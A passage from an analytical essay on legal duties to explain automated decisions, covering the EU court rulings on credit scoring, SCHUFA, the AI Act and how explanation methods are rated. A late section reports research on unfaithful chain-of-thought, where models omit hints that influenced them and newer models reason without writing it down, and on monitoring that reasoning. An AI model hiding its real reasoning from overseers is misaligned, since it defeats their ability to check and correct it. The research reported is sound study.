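The ruling is harder to apply to approximate explanations. The Court did not discuss LIME, SHAP or any other explanation software, and the expert's list suggests that Dun & Bradstreet used a formula with a value for each factor, which people can describe exactly. A lender whose model combines hundreds of inputs would have to leave out most of the procedure to be concise, and might send a short list of SHAP values. One judge could accept this list as a summary of the principles applied, and another reject it because the customer would misread it.

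The Court said that complexity does not relieve a company of its duty to explain. This gives some support to Selbst and Powles's strict view of technology that companies cannot explain, but the Court did not prohibit any kind of model.

The Vienna court had asked whether the information must be detailed enough for the person to determine if it is accurate. It warned that otherwise any company could give incorrect information and the right would be useless. The Court of Justice answered this question together with two others, and its answer includes no separate right to verify an explanation. It did not adopt the expert's list or the proposed year of comparison scores. It treated accuracy mainly as a question of whether the person's data are correct, which she can check by requesting a copy.

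The court gave CK more help with the contradiction between the two results. If the bureau had not sent her the profile it made for the operator, she could demand it. The bureau would also have to explain how it produced that profile and why the result differed from the one it had sent her. A customer who obtains the real score can therefore check whether an explanation leads to that score. This check would expose the bureau in the example above, but not one that invents a plausible reason for the correct score.

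Beyond that, she depends on others with more access. A data protection authority can order a company to hand over any information the authority needs for its work, and a court can appoint an expert, as the Vienna court did. The authority or the expert could run the model on altered data to see whether a stated reason holds. The ruling leaves authorities and courts to decide whether to run such tests and how closely an explanation must match the model's behavior.

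Authorities can more easily fine a company that gives no proper answer at all, as in the Hamburg and Berlin cases described at the beginning. They can establish that failure by reading the correspondence, but they need knowledge of the model to prove that a clear explanation is false.

Enforcement can also be so slow that few people would pursue a dispute as small as CK's, which concerned a €10 phone contract. More than five years passed between her victory in the Federal Administrative Court and the Court of Justice's judgment of February 2025, which the Vienna court then still had to apply. Part of the delay came from the Court of Justice, which suspended her case until it had decided the one about SCHUFA.

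### The procedure for trade secrets

Austrian law made CK's position worse because it generally denied people access to their data if disclosure would compromise a company's business or trade secrets. Even an honest company could use this rule to avoid explaining a decision, and the rule could also help a company conceal that an explanation it had given was false.

The Court of Justice held that the GDPR does not permit such a rule. In its place the Court set out a procedure, which also applies when an explanation would reveal other people's personal data:

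1. A company that believes the information contains a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court handling the case.
2. The authority or court weighs the company's interests against the person's in that particular case.
3. It then decides how much she may see, which can be all of the information or part of it.

A legislature cannot fix the outcome of the second step in advance, and a company cannot refuse the person all information in order to protect secrets. Staff of data protection authorities have a duty of professional secrecy, so a company can disclose its method to them without giving it to competitors.

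This procedure greatly weakens an old objection to explanation duties, that companies would have to publish their models. It also lets the authority or court see the method the company actually used. The Vienna court had asked whether the authority or court should use this access to check that the company's explanation is accurate, but the Court of Justice's answer described only the weighing of interests. A judge who has both the method and the explanation could easily compare them, but the ruling does not expressly require it.

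The person also has to complain or sue before any of this happens. She may never do so if the explanation she receives is plausible and she has no contradictory score to make her suspicious.

### SCHUFA's four appeals

German courts soon had to apply both rulings to SCHUFA. According to Blasek (2025), a presentation to a German conference, the bureau had told people only roughly how it calculated scores, for example that it used "logistic regression", but not which individual facts counted or how heavily. If that is the whole method, it is simple enough that SCHUFA could explain a score faithfully by reporting the weighted inputs it adds up, without any post-hoc software. People lacked such an explanation because the details were kept secret.

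*Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes a letter that one claimant received from SCHUFA in October 2023. A table listed every score about him that SCHUFA had sent to its customers in the previous twelve months, with a rating for each type of data, from "++" down to "–". Scores sent to the same bank put the probability that he would meet his obligations at between 2.13% and 22.43%, and nothing in the letter explained the tenfold difference. The letter also gave a "base score" of 20.22%.

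The data types were broad. *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) lists them from the written judgments: past payment defaults, credit activity in the previous year, use of credit, length of credit history, sometimes address data, and a "general" group that included date of birth, gender and the number of addresses a person had used. Someone who saw a minus beside "general data" could not tell whether their age or their number of addresses had caused it, or whether that minus mattered more than a plus elsewhere.

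In October 2025 the higher regional court in Dresden ordered the credit bureau SCHUFA to disclose the weights of the criteria that most strongly influenced the score, and to explain how informative the score was. It did not require SCHUFA to disclose the algorithm. SCHUFA appealed in this case and three similar ones, and on 21 October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice set aside the parts of all four judgments that had gone against SCHUFA. It sent the cases back to Dresden for a new hearing.

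SCHUFA won because the Dresden court had thought it irrelevant whether the scores had affected the claimants. The Federal Court held that the right to an explanation applies only if a third party relied mainly on the score to make a decision about the person. This may exclude the base score, which SCHUFA says it calculates only to inform the person and never sends to anyone else. The Dresden court must now check whether that is true. If it is, the GDPR may not entitle people to an explanation of the one score that SCHUFA produces specially for them. But it is more important to explain the scores that banks receive, and CK's case shows how misleading a separate score for the customer can be.

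### What the German court gave claimants

The Federal Court made it much easier for refused applicants to prove that a score had mattered. Earlier, OLG Nürnberg's *Hinweisbeschluss v. 24.06.2025* (2025), an order from the higher regional court in Nuremberg, had put the burden of proof on the applicant, who therefore had to prove what had happened inside a bank. The court declined to make the bureau supply the missing facts because the bureau also had no insight into how its customers made decisions.

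The applicant now needs to show only that SCHUFA sent a score to a company and that the company, or an affiliated one, made an adverse decision about a contract with her at around the same time. The court then presumes that the decision rested mainly on the score. *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (Hubrig, 2026) compares this to lightning and thunder, since people may assume that lightning caused the thunder that closely followed it. SCHUFA can still try to cast doubt on the presumption, but not knowing what happens inside banks now weakens its own case instead of the applicant's.

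SCHUFA also argued that German banking law obliges banks to assess creditworthiness independently. The court was not persuaded, because this duty does not show how much weight banks give the score in practice.

The Federal Court found that the 2023 letter was not enough where the right applies. Pfitzer reports that SCHUFA must explain what criteria it used to reach the rating for each data type and how it weighed the types against one another. It must also address obvious questions, such as why scores differ widely. As in the Austrian case, it does not have to disclose a complex formula or every step of the calculation.

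The court also rejected SCHUFA's general claim that such an explanation would reveal a trade secret, although in 2014 it had let SCHUFA keep its weights and comparison groups secret. A court or authority must weigh even a genuine trade secret against the competing interests. SCHUFA may still be able to protect particular details.

The claimants must rewrite two of their requests because the court found them too vague. One used "most strongly" to describe the criteria that SCHUFA should disclose. The objection to this wording is reasonable because the ranking of factors can depend on whom the person is compared with, as with American scorecards. The other request was for an explanation of how informative a score is, and here the court added that the GDPR gives no right to information about a scoring model's scientific soundness. Even a customer who receives a true explanation of a bad score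 therefore has no right under the GDPR to learn how often such scores are wrong.

Hubrig criticises the judgments for giving people access to the method only after it has harmed them. Someone planning to apply for a mortgage cannot demand an explanation in advance, although she can request her data and correct mistakes. The text of the GDPR partly supports the court, because Article 15 refers to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. But the article requires information "at least in those cases". Hubrig argues that the court has turned a right that lets people control their own data into one that helps them limit damage afterwards.

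SCHUFA replaced its score while the cases were pending. The new method took effect on 17 March 2026, according to Huertas's *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*, and Hubrig writes that it uses twelve criteria. Having so few criteria could make exact explanations practical if people can see the value they receive for each one and how the values add up. vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026) deals with consumers' continuing complaints about how transparent and understandable the score is. SCHUFA says it holds data on about 68 million people, so even a small flaw in its explanations could affect many of them.

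### New duties for lenders

The court rulings mostly concern credit bureaus, but the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, places a duty on lenders. If a lender uses automated processing of personal data to assess a consumer's creditworthiness, the consumer can ask the lender for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing. The consumer can also give their point of view and ask for a human to review the decision.

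The word "involves" makes this duty broader than the GDPR's, which covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. Under the directive, an applicant does not have to show that the loan officer merely approved the software's recommendation, or that the bank relied mainly on a score. But the directive does not prescribe a test of whether the explanation she receives accurately describes the model. A bank that buys a score from a credit bureau can explain how it used the score but may know very little about how the bureau calculated it, so the applicant may have to ask the bureau.

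Germany was late in putting the directive into national law. Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026), the committee report on the German bill, gives member states' deadline as 20 November 2025 but is itself dated 15 April 2026. The governing parties used the bill to add a rule on scoring to Germany's data protection act, in response to the 2023 SCHUFA ruling. Bitkom (2026), the digital industry's association, supported the aim of legal certainty but thought the draft failed to achieve it, and objected to a complete ban on using address data. The new rule took effect on 20 November 2026.

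### Changes to the GDPR and British law

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting the first two paragraphs of Article 22 as part of a package of changes to digital laws. The article would list the conditions under which companies may make automated decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. It would also clarify that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it, which would help lenders that want to automate fully.

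The proposal keeps the right to contest a decision and the wording of Article 15 on which CK relied. It would also let companies refuse access requests from people who abuse the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. Depending on how courts read that provision, a company might argue that requesting an explanation to prepare a lawsuit is an abuse. The European Parliament and the Council must agree to the changes.

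The United Kingdom kept the GDPR's text when it left the EU but has since replaced Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets companies automate significant decisions in more circumstances, with stricter limits for sensitive data such as health records. Companies must still tell people about these decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved, so a token approval does not exempt the decision from the rules. British courts may consider the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* ruling but don't have to follow it.

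## Explanation duties in the EU AI Act, 2021–2026

A bank that buys its credit model from a software company can explain a refusal only as well as that company has explained the model to the bank. The EU's AI Act obliges software companies to explain their products to the banks that buy them. The GDPR does not, although it gives the refused applicant rights against whoever used her data to make the decision. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024, with most of its duties due to start in August 2026.

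The explanation duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which the Act lists in two annexes. Annex I covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Annex III lists uses of AI in decisions about people, including credit scoring, hiring, school admissions, public benefits and the pricing of life and health insurance.

### Who must explain what

| Provision | Who owes it | To whom | What they must explain | When |
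| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Article 11 and Annex IV | Provider | Authorities and independent assessors | The system's design, logic, parameters and performance | Before the system goes on the market |
| Article 13 | Provider | Deployer | What the system can and cannot do, and how to interpret its output | With the system, in its instructions for use |
| Article 14 | Provider, through the system's design | The deployer's staff | Enough for them to interpret an output and overrule it | While the system is in use |
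| Article 26(11) | Deployer | The person affected | That a high-risk system is involved in a decision about her | Without her having to ask |
| Article 86 | Deployer | The person affected | The system's role in the decision, and the decision's main elements | After the decision, on request |

None of these provisions specifies an explanation method or sets a test of faithfulness. Sovrano and colleagues infer from the purpose of the duties that Articles 11, 13, 14 and 86 make faithfulness mandatory.

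Article 13 comes closest to an accuracy standard, requiring instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". A provider writes them before anyone has applied for a loan, so they can be correct only about the system in general. The instructions could correctly describe a panel on the bank's screen as displaying SHAP values, even if those values mislead the loan officer.

Article 14 comes closest to mentioning explanation software. The provider must design the system so that the deployer's staff can interpret its output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available, and remain aware that people tend to over-rely on such systems. These aims can conflict, since explanations often made people less accurate when the model was wrong in Bansal and colleagues' experiments.

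Article 11 gives the person affected no right to see the technical documentation. Article 77 lets public bodies that enforce equality law obtain it through the authority that supervises the system, and it could help them investigate a discriminatory model. But documentation of a whole system cannot show whether the bank gave one applicant the right reasons.

### A late addition

Neither the Commission's proposal nor the draft that the Council agreed in December 2022 gave people a right to an explanation. The European Parliament added one in June 2023, according to Wendehorst and Dorffner's *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO* (2025), a legal opinion published by Austria's social affairs ministry. Legislators had disagreed over whether the Act should remain a product safety law or also give rights to individuals. Wendehorst and Dorffner trace the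 right to an explanation, now Article 86, at least indirectly to an earlier opinion in which Wendehorst proposed individual rights. BEUC, the umbrella group for Europe's national consumer organisations, also takes some credit in *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026).

The right applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of an Annex III system, except one used for the safety of critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must believe it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

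This goes further than the GDPR in one respect, because it applies even when a human took a real part in the decision. A recital narrows it to decisions based mainly on the system's output. Wendehorst and Dorffner argue that any use that could substantially influence the result should count, because otherwise the article would add almost nothing to the GDPR after the Court of Justice's 2023 SCHUFA ruling.

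Article 86 also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. A refused borrower will therefore usually have to rely on the GDPR or the new Consumer Credit Directive. The article matters more to, for example, a job applicant rejected by a recruiter who read a software ranking but also considered the application herself. The recruiter's involvement may take the decision outside the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, even though the ranking may still have been the main basis for it.

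Article 86 requires explanations to be "clear and meaningful" but does not expressly require them to be true. BEUC argues that the Court of Justice's interpretation of "meaningful information" in the GDPR, given in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, carries over to Article 86. If so, a deployer would have to describe how the system actually treated the person's data, and a clear but false account would breach the Act. This reading is reasonable because both provisions exist to help people exercise other rights.

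The article had no case law in February 2025, when Hospes, Müller and colleagues (2025) noted in *Enlightenment 4.0* that it gives companies no detailed instructions on what to tell people. A first request for a ruling, in *Yettel Bulgaria*, had reached the Court of Justice in November 2024.

### What applies now

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules less than a week before they were due to start. Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to Annex I systems. These sections contain four of the five duties in the table: technical documentation, instructions for deployers, human oversight and the duty to tell people that a system is in use.

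The new regulation changes neither the text nor the starting date of Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. The list of amendments goes from Article 77 straight to Article 95. The right to an explanation has therefore formally applied since 2 August 2026, the date given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. The same site's page on Article 13 gives the later dates.

The right to an explanation kept its original application date because legislators had placed it apart from the other duties of deployers. Wendehorst and Dorffner agree with commentators who think it belonged with those duties, near Article 26. Its date would then have moved to December 2027 with the rest.

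The right is hard to use on its own. Deployers do not yet have to tell people that a high-risk system was involved, so the rejected job applicant may not know there is anything to ask about. If she does ask, the employer may be unable to answer, because the provider does not yet have to supply instructions on how to interpret the ranking. As a partial remedy for the first problem, Wendehorst and Dorffner suggest that a company should have to give some account of how it reached its decision if there are objective signs that it used such a system, for example because most companies in its sector do.

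It is also uncertain whether any system counts as high-risk yet. Article 86 covers "a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III", but the regulation postponed Article 6, which classifies the listed systems as high-risk. An employer could argue that no system is high-risk in law before December 2027. The applicant could reply that Annex III already identifies the systems, and that legislators chose to leave Article 86 unchanged when they rewrote the timetable.

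A transitional clause, Article 111, may be a greater obstacle. As now worded, it applies the Act to "operators" of high-risk systems that reached the market before the new starting date only if the systems' designs change significantly after that date. "Operators" includes deployers, and the clause makes an exception for the Act's prohibited practices but not for Article 86. Any system an employer uses in 2026 has reached the market before December 2027. Taken literally, the clause suspends Article 86 for private deployers until then, and for as long afterwards as an older system's design does not change significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

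The clause can also protect systems that providers sell later. According to a recital, once one unit of a system is lawfully on the market, the provider can keep selling others of the same type without additional obligations, as long as the design does not change. A software company could therefore sell a 2027 credit model to a new bank in 2029 without the documentation that a new model would need. Lenders retrain their models on fresh data, and the clause does not specify whether that counts as a significant change in design.

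A court could read the clause more narrowly, because the recital is mainly about sparing providers from redesigning and recertifying existing products, and a deployer can often explain a decision without any redesign. But the wording favours the companies, and a claimant who relied on Article 86 in late 2026 could easily lose. A refused borrower still has her other rights, but the job applicant may have no other right to an explanation under EU law.

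### Standards, guidelines and penalties

The Act leaves technical detail to harmonised standards, which European standardisation organisations write at the Commission's request. A provider that follows such a standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The organisations fell behind schedule, and the Parliament and Council gave the lack of standards as a main reason for the postponement. The new dates are fixed, whether or not the standards are ready by then.

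A standard could fill gaps in the Act, for example by requiring a test of whether a built-in explanation tool matches the model. But the standards for high-risk systems concern Chapter III, so even a good one would not directly cover the explanation a deployer gives under Article 86.

The Commission's guidelines are also incomplete. It published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 July, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). The lawyer Jade Kowalski (2026) still described them as a draft on 13 August. The Commission must also write guidelines on the requirements in Articles 8 to 15, which include documentation, instructions and oversight, and on the duties in Articles 25 and 26, but its mandate to write them does not mention Article 86.

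Someone who receives no explanation can complain to a national market surveillance authority, but when FPF wrote, only a few countries, including Ireland and Italy, had notified the Commission of their contact points. Penalties for breaching Article 86 are also less certain than those for other duties. Deployers that breach Article 26, for example by not telling people that a system is in use, face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The Act's list of duties that carry these fines does not include Article 86, and the 2026 regulation added only a different duty to it. Wendehorst and Dorffner argue that member states must still provide effective penalties, but each can choose its own.

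They also think compensation would be hard to win. A claimant would have to prove that the deployer breached Article 86, that the breach deprived her of a chance to challenge the decision, and that the challenge would have succeeded. If the explanation was plausible but false, she would first have to discover that it was false. Austria's consumer conciliation bodies offer a cheaper route, but they handle disputes over concluded contracts, so they would probably turn away someone whose loan application was rejected.

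### How providers and deployers prepare

*Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide from aai-institute, matches engineering practices to the paragraphs of Article 13 of the Act and lists explainability techniques as a source of information for explaining a system's output. A provider following such a guide might run SHAP on its model, put the charts in the technical documentation and show feature attributions on the loan officer's screen. This would be evidence that the provider had used a recognised tool, but the provider would have to test separately whether the tool describes the model correctly.

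Sovrano and colleagues similarly recommend that companies keep SHAP-based diagnostics in the technical file and show users simpler rule lists or decision trees. For the Annex IV documentation, they suggest compressing SHAP's results into a summary made of rules or a tree. They want companies to choose deliberately what detail to lose and to record that choice, which is sensible. But such a summary simplifies SHAP's account of the model, and both the account and the simplification can be wrong. If SHAP identifies the right main factor in 90% of cases, the summary reproduces SHAP's answer in 90%, and the errors are independent, both steps are right in only 81% of cases.

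The bank at the end of this chain can check very little. Suppose a refused applicant asks for the main elements of the decision, and the loan officer's screen lists "card balances" first. The bank has her data and her score, but it may not know which comparison group the provider used for SHAP. Unless its contract allows it, the bank may also be unable to run the model with a lower balance to see whether the score changes. Article 13 entitles the bank to instructions, but not to run such tests.

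The 2026 regulation strengthened companies' access to information and technology from their suppliers. Under the new wording of Article 25, a company that sells a high-risk system must have a written agreement with the suppliers of any models and tools inside it, specifying the information and technical access the company needs to comply. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose AI model. The exemption would cover the developers of open-source SHAP software, leaving the company that builds SHAP into a product to establish whether it works there.

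Deployers' staff also need to know how to handle requests for an explanation. Hospes and colleagues found that employees who receive them often do not, and their project produced one manual for companies and another for consumers.

### Scoring the methods

Sovrano and colleagues tried to tell companies which explanation methods best fit each duty. They chose ten methods that appeared in at least 10 of 30 surveys of the field, and rated each from 1 to 5 on seven properties. Three of these properties concern faithfulness to the model. The researchers read Article 86 as requiring two of the three, that an explanation include only features that influenced the output ("no false positives") and that it include all of them ("no false negatives"). They gave SHAP a 5 for both and a 3 for the third, how fully an explanation covers the model's reasoning.

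ChatGPT drafted the ratings, and the researchers then changed every one, based on a comparison of the methods' strengths and weaknesses in published work rather than on new experiments. They say the ratings are meaningful only relative to the other methods in the set, and that SHAP's two 5s apply to exact values, since approximations can be less faithful.

To calculate a score for Article 86, they average the ratings for the properties it requires within each of three groups, and then average the groups. Resistance to manipulation counts half as much as stability, because they read the law as only partly requiring it. SHAP's ratings, divided by five, give 1.0 for faithfulness, 0.8 for robustness and 0.6 for brevity:

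(1.0 + 0.8 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.8

The table compares SHAP with three of the other methods. RuleSHAP builds a set of rules from SHAP values. LIME's total follows from the same formula.

| Method | No false positives | No false negatives | Stability | Resistance to manipulation | Brevity | Article 86 score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SHAP | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0.68 |
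| RuleSHAP | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.40 |

These numbers are less precise than they look. A rating of 1 means that a method lacks the property entirely, yet a method rated 1 on every property would still score 0.2. The ranking held when the researchers changed the weights they had given to the legal requirements by up to 0.2, but they did not report the same check for the ratings, which matter more. If SHAP's two 5s were 3s, its score would fall to 0.67, slightly below that of anchors.

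Those 5s are doubtful even for exact SHAP values, which Marques-Silva and Huang found often give weight to irrelevant features. The first 5 could be defended if a feature "influences" the output whenever the model uses it at all, because interventional SHAP does avoid false positives in that sense. The second 5 is harder to defend, because Bilodeau and colleagues showed that a feature can have a SHAP value of zero even though changing it would alter the score. The 4 for stability also looks generous, because SHAP's ranking of features changed from run to run in Hwang and colleagues' tests.

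Günther and colleagues concluded nearly the opposite, that such methods are unsuitable for the Act, because an explanation of a complicated model may rule out almost nothing about how the model behaves. The two groups disagree partly because they asked different questions. Sovrano and colleagues ranked ten methods against one another, and the highest-ranked method could still be inadequate. They themselves warn that a high score does not prove compliance.

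The objection matters most for documentation and human oversight, because authorities and staff need to know how a system behaves in cases they have not seen. Article 86 requires only an explanation of the main elements of one decision. In Blattner and Spiess's tests on American credit files, some SHAP tools did reasonably well at a similar task and LIME did badly. A provider could therefore use SHAP to propose the main elements, provided it had tested the tool on the model it was selling rather than relying on a rating of 5 or a general proof.

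### Consumers' demands and the case for delay

BEUC fears that without clear guidance Article 86 will become a purely formal obligation, much like the symbolic compliance that Edelman described. In January 2026 it asked for guidelines under which deployers would explain significant decisions without waiting for a request. A deployer that thought no explanation was due would have to give its reasons within a short, fixed period. The explanation would cover the system's purpose, the specific data it used about the person, any other inputs, and how these led to the outcome. If the explanation suggested a breach of the Act, the person could take it to a market surveillance authority.

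Automatic explanations would solve one of the article's worst problems, that people do not know when to ask for one. But BEUC also expects an explanation to help consumers discover that a provider trained a system on biased data or failed to validate it, and an account of one decision can rarely show either. None of BEUC's four recommendations calls for a test of whether the explanation is true. A company could meet all four by promptly sending every customer a detailed list of SHAP values that misdescribed its model.

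The legislators accepted the case for giving businesses more time and flexibility. The Parliament and Council wrote that delays in publishing standards and setting up national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected, and that keeping the original date would have raised costs without justification. A provider that documented its system in early 2026 might have had to start again when the standards appeared. Small and medium-sized companies may also use a simplified form for technical documentation, and since July 2026 so may larger companies with fewer than 750 employees.

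The regulation also relaxed the duty on providers and deployers to take measures to ensure that staff have a sufficient understanding of AI. They now only have to take measures to support the development of that understanding. The legislators thought a strict duty would not suit every kind of company, especially small ones. But the change may weaken human oversight, because even data scientists readily over-trusted explanation tools in Kaur and colleagues' study.

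The argument from missing standards is fairly strong for technical documentation, which assessors have to judge against common criteria, but weaker for duties to the people affected. A deployer does not need a technical standard to tell a job applicant that software ranked her, and American lenders began sending reasons for refusals in 1977 with little more than a regulation and a sample form.

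## Interpretability as a possible legal requirement for large AI models

The AI Act's right to an explanation covers listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring. Neither the EU nor the United States yet requires the developer of a large AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to show that it understands how the model works inside. The closest proposals would make developers disclose their safety practices or open their models to outside testing.

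Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes Claude, made the best-known case for such understanding in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He argued that developers can't rule out deception by a model unless they can see how it arrives at its outputs. He hoped that researchers would eventually be able to scan a model for faults as doctors scan a brain. Even so, he opposed requiring such scans by law "at least at this stage", because it was unclear what the law should make companies do. He wanted companies to disclose how they use interpretability to test models before release. He also wrote that Anthropic would try to sell interpretability to industries that need to explain their decisions, and gave mortgage lending as an example where the law prevents the use of opaque models. Sellers of SHAP software had already identified the same demand.

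Governments have mostly encouraged interpretability research. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended a DARPA-led programme on interpretability but put no duty on developers. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published the same month, is voluntary and mentions transparency into models' written reasoning only as an example of an emerging safety measure. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks but not to use interpretability.

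In July 2026 two members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act. The sponsors' summary lists model cards (published descriptions of a model), risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, but no duty to explain a model's internal workings (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). OpenAI has endorsed compulsory outside reviews (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). Senate negotiators drafted a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Another Senate measure would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure (Gold, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, 2026). House committees had approved 11 AI bills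 by mid-September, but none had reached the floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

### What models write about their reasons

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a regulator might ask to read it. In 2025 Anthropic tested how far such reasoning can be trusted. Its researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably influenced it, and faithful reasoning would mention the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it in 25% of such cases, and that of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so more detail did not indicate greater faithfulness.

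Those models are old now, and planted hints are an artificial test, but newer models may be harder to check by reading their reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A regulator who relied on the written reasoning would miss whatever the model left out, even if nothing it wrote was false.

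A language model that explains a decision made by other software can also mislead people by giving only one of several true reasons. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) tested 20 language models on explaining refusals by seven rule systems, including simplified versions of the American rules for food assistance, public housing and student aid. In the main test, each model saw the rules, the request and the decision, and the researcher could calculate every true reason exactly. One family had net assets of more than $100,000 and owned a home it could live in, either of which bars a family from public housing. Google's Gemma-4-12B mentioned only the assets. If the family brought its assets under the limit and reapplied, the agency would refuse it again because of the home.

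Arunkumar V shows that an explanation can tell people how to reverse a refusal only if it names at least one fact from every independent reason for it. Suppose one rule excludes people with high incomes and low rents, and another excludes people with high incomes and large savings. Income is part of both reasons, so naming income is enough. But if a family is refused for its assets and also for owning a home, the two reasons share no fact, so the explanation has to name both. In six of the seven systems, giving a single reason would not have been enough for at least 95% of refusals with several independent reasons.

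Of the 17,859 explanations that stated at least one true reason in full, 37% left the person refused even if they acted on the explanation. Checking whether the stated reasons were true did not help identify these explanations, scoring 0.49 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A strong language model did notice the problem when asked whether acting on the explanation would work. When a refusal had several reasons, the most advanced models explained how to overturn it in 92% to 99% of cases, but the success rate fell below 80% for most of the reasoning models tested when there were four or more reasons.

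These models were describing rules they could read, which is easier than describing themselves. The result shows that a legal duty to give true reasons can be too weak even when everybody complies. American lenders must disclose all their principal reasons. That requirement would have helped the family, whereas a rule that only prohibited false explanations would not have.

### Testing claims about a network's parts

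Mechanistic interpretability studies a network's internal parts and does not depend on what the model writes. The smallest part is usually the neuron, a unit that combines the numbers it receives into one number. Researchers hypothesize what a part does, then change it while the network is running and check whether the output changes as they predicted.

Amodei gives the example of a model that answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Inside the network, the signal for Dallas appears to trigger one for Texas, which together with "capital" leads to Austin. If this is right, replacing the Texas signal with the one for California should change the answer to Sacramento. If the answer is still Austin, either the account is wrong or the network has another route to that answer.

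Early researchers found neurons in image networks that responded to wheels or cars, but most neurons in language models seemed to respond to many unrelated things. The usual explanation, called superposition, was that a network has more concepts to store than neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons. Researchers therefore trained second networks, called sparse autoencoders, to rewrite the activity of many neurons as a short list of "features", each ideally a single concept. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet. When it strengthened the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

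A sparse autoencoder is a kind of surrogate, since people study it in place of the network itself. In October 2026, Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that studying this surrogate had been largely unnecessary. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job if a neuron's positive and negative outputs are counted separately. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. The two studies used different models, tools and definitions, and Cammarata calls the new claim a working hypothesis and says the exact figure depends on what counts as one job.

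In Goodfire's follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested written descriptions of neurons by intervening on the model. They switched a neuron off and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. They then put back values that another model had guessed from the neuron's description alone. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair. LIME and SHAP explanations seldom undergo a test like this, which shows when a description is wrong.

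Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers in an Anthropic fellowship programme, reached similar conclusions in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what neurons contribute to the output as well as what makes them fire. They describe a neuron in a Llama model that promotes the word "John" both in a passage about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in one about the Gospel writer John. An automated description of when the neuron fires did not mention John. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

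The practical results are more mixed. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that neurons helped an auditor discover behaviours deliberately trained into a model. But classifiers trained on labelled examples usually detected harmful text better than neurons did, and such classifiers need not provide any explanation.

Other researchers doubt that single neurons are easy to interpret. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, 2026) reports that even the neurons most strongly tied to one concept respond to several, and proposes interpreting different ranges of a neuron's activity separately. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each word or word fragment to keep their prediction error from rising more than 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number grew from about 14,000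 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. Even if each neuron had a clear label, a list of 286,000 labels would be too long for anyone to read as an explanation of one word. A developer would have to summarise the list and then test whether the summary was faithful.

### What a rule tied to one method would have fixed in place

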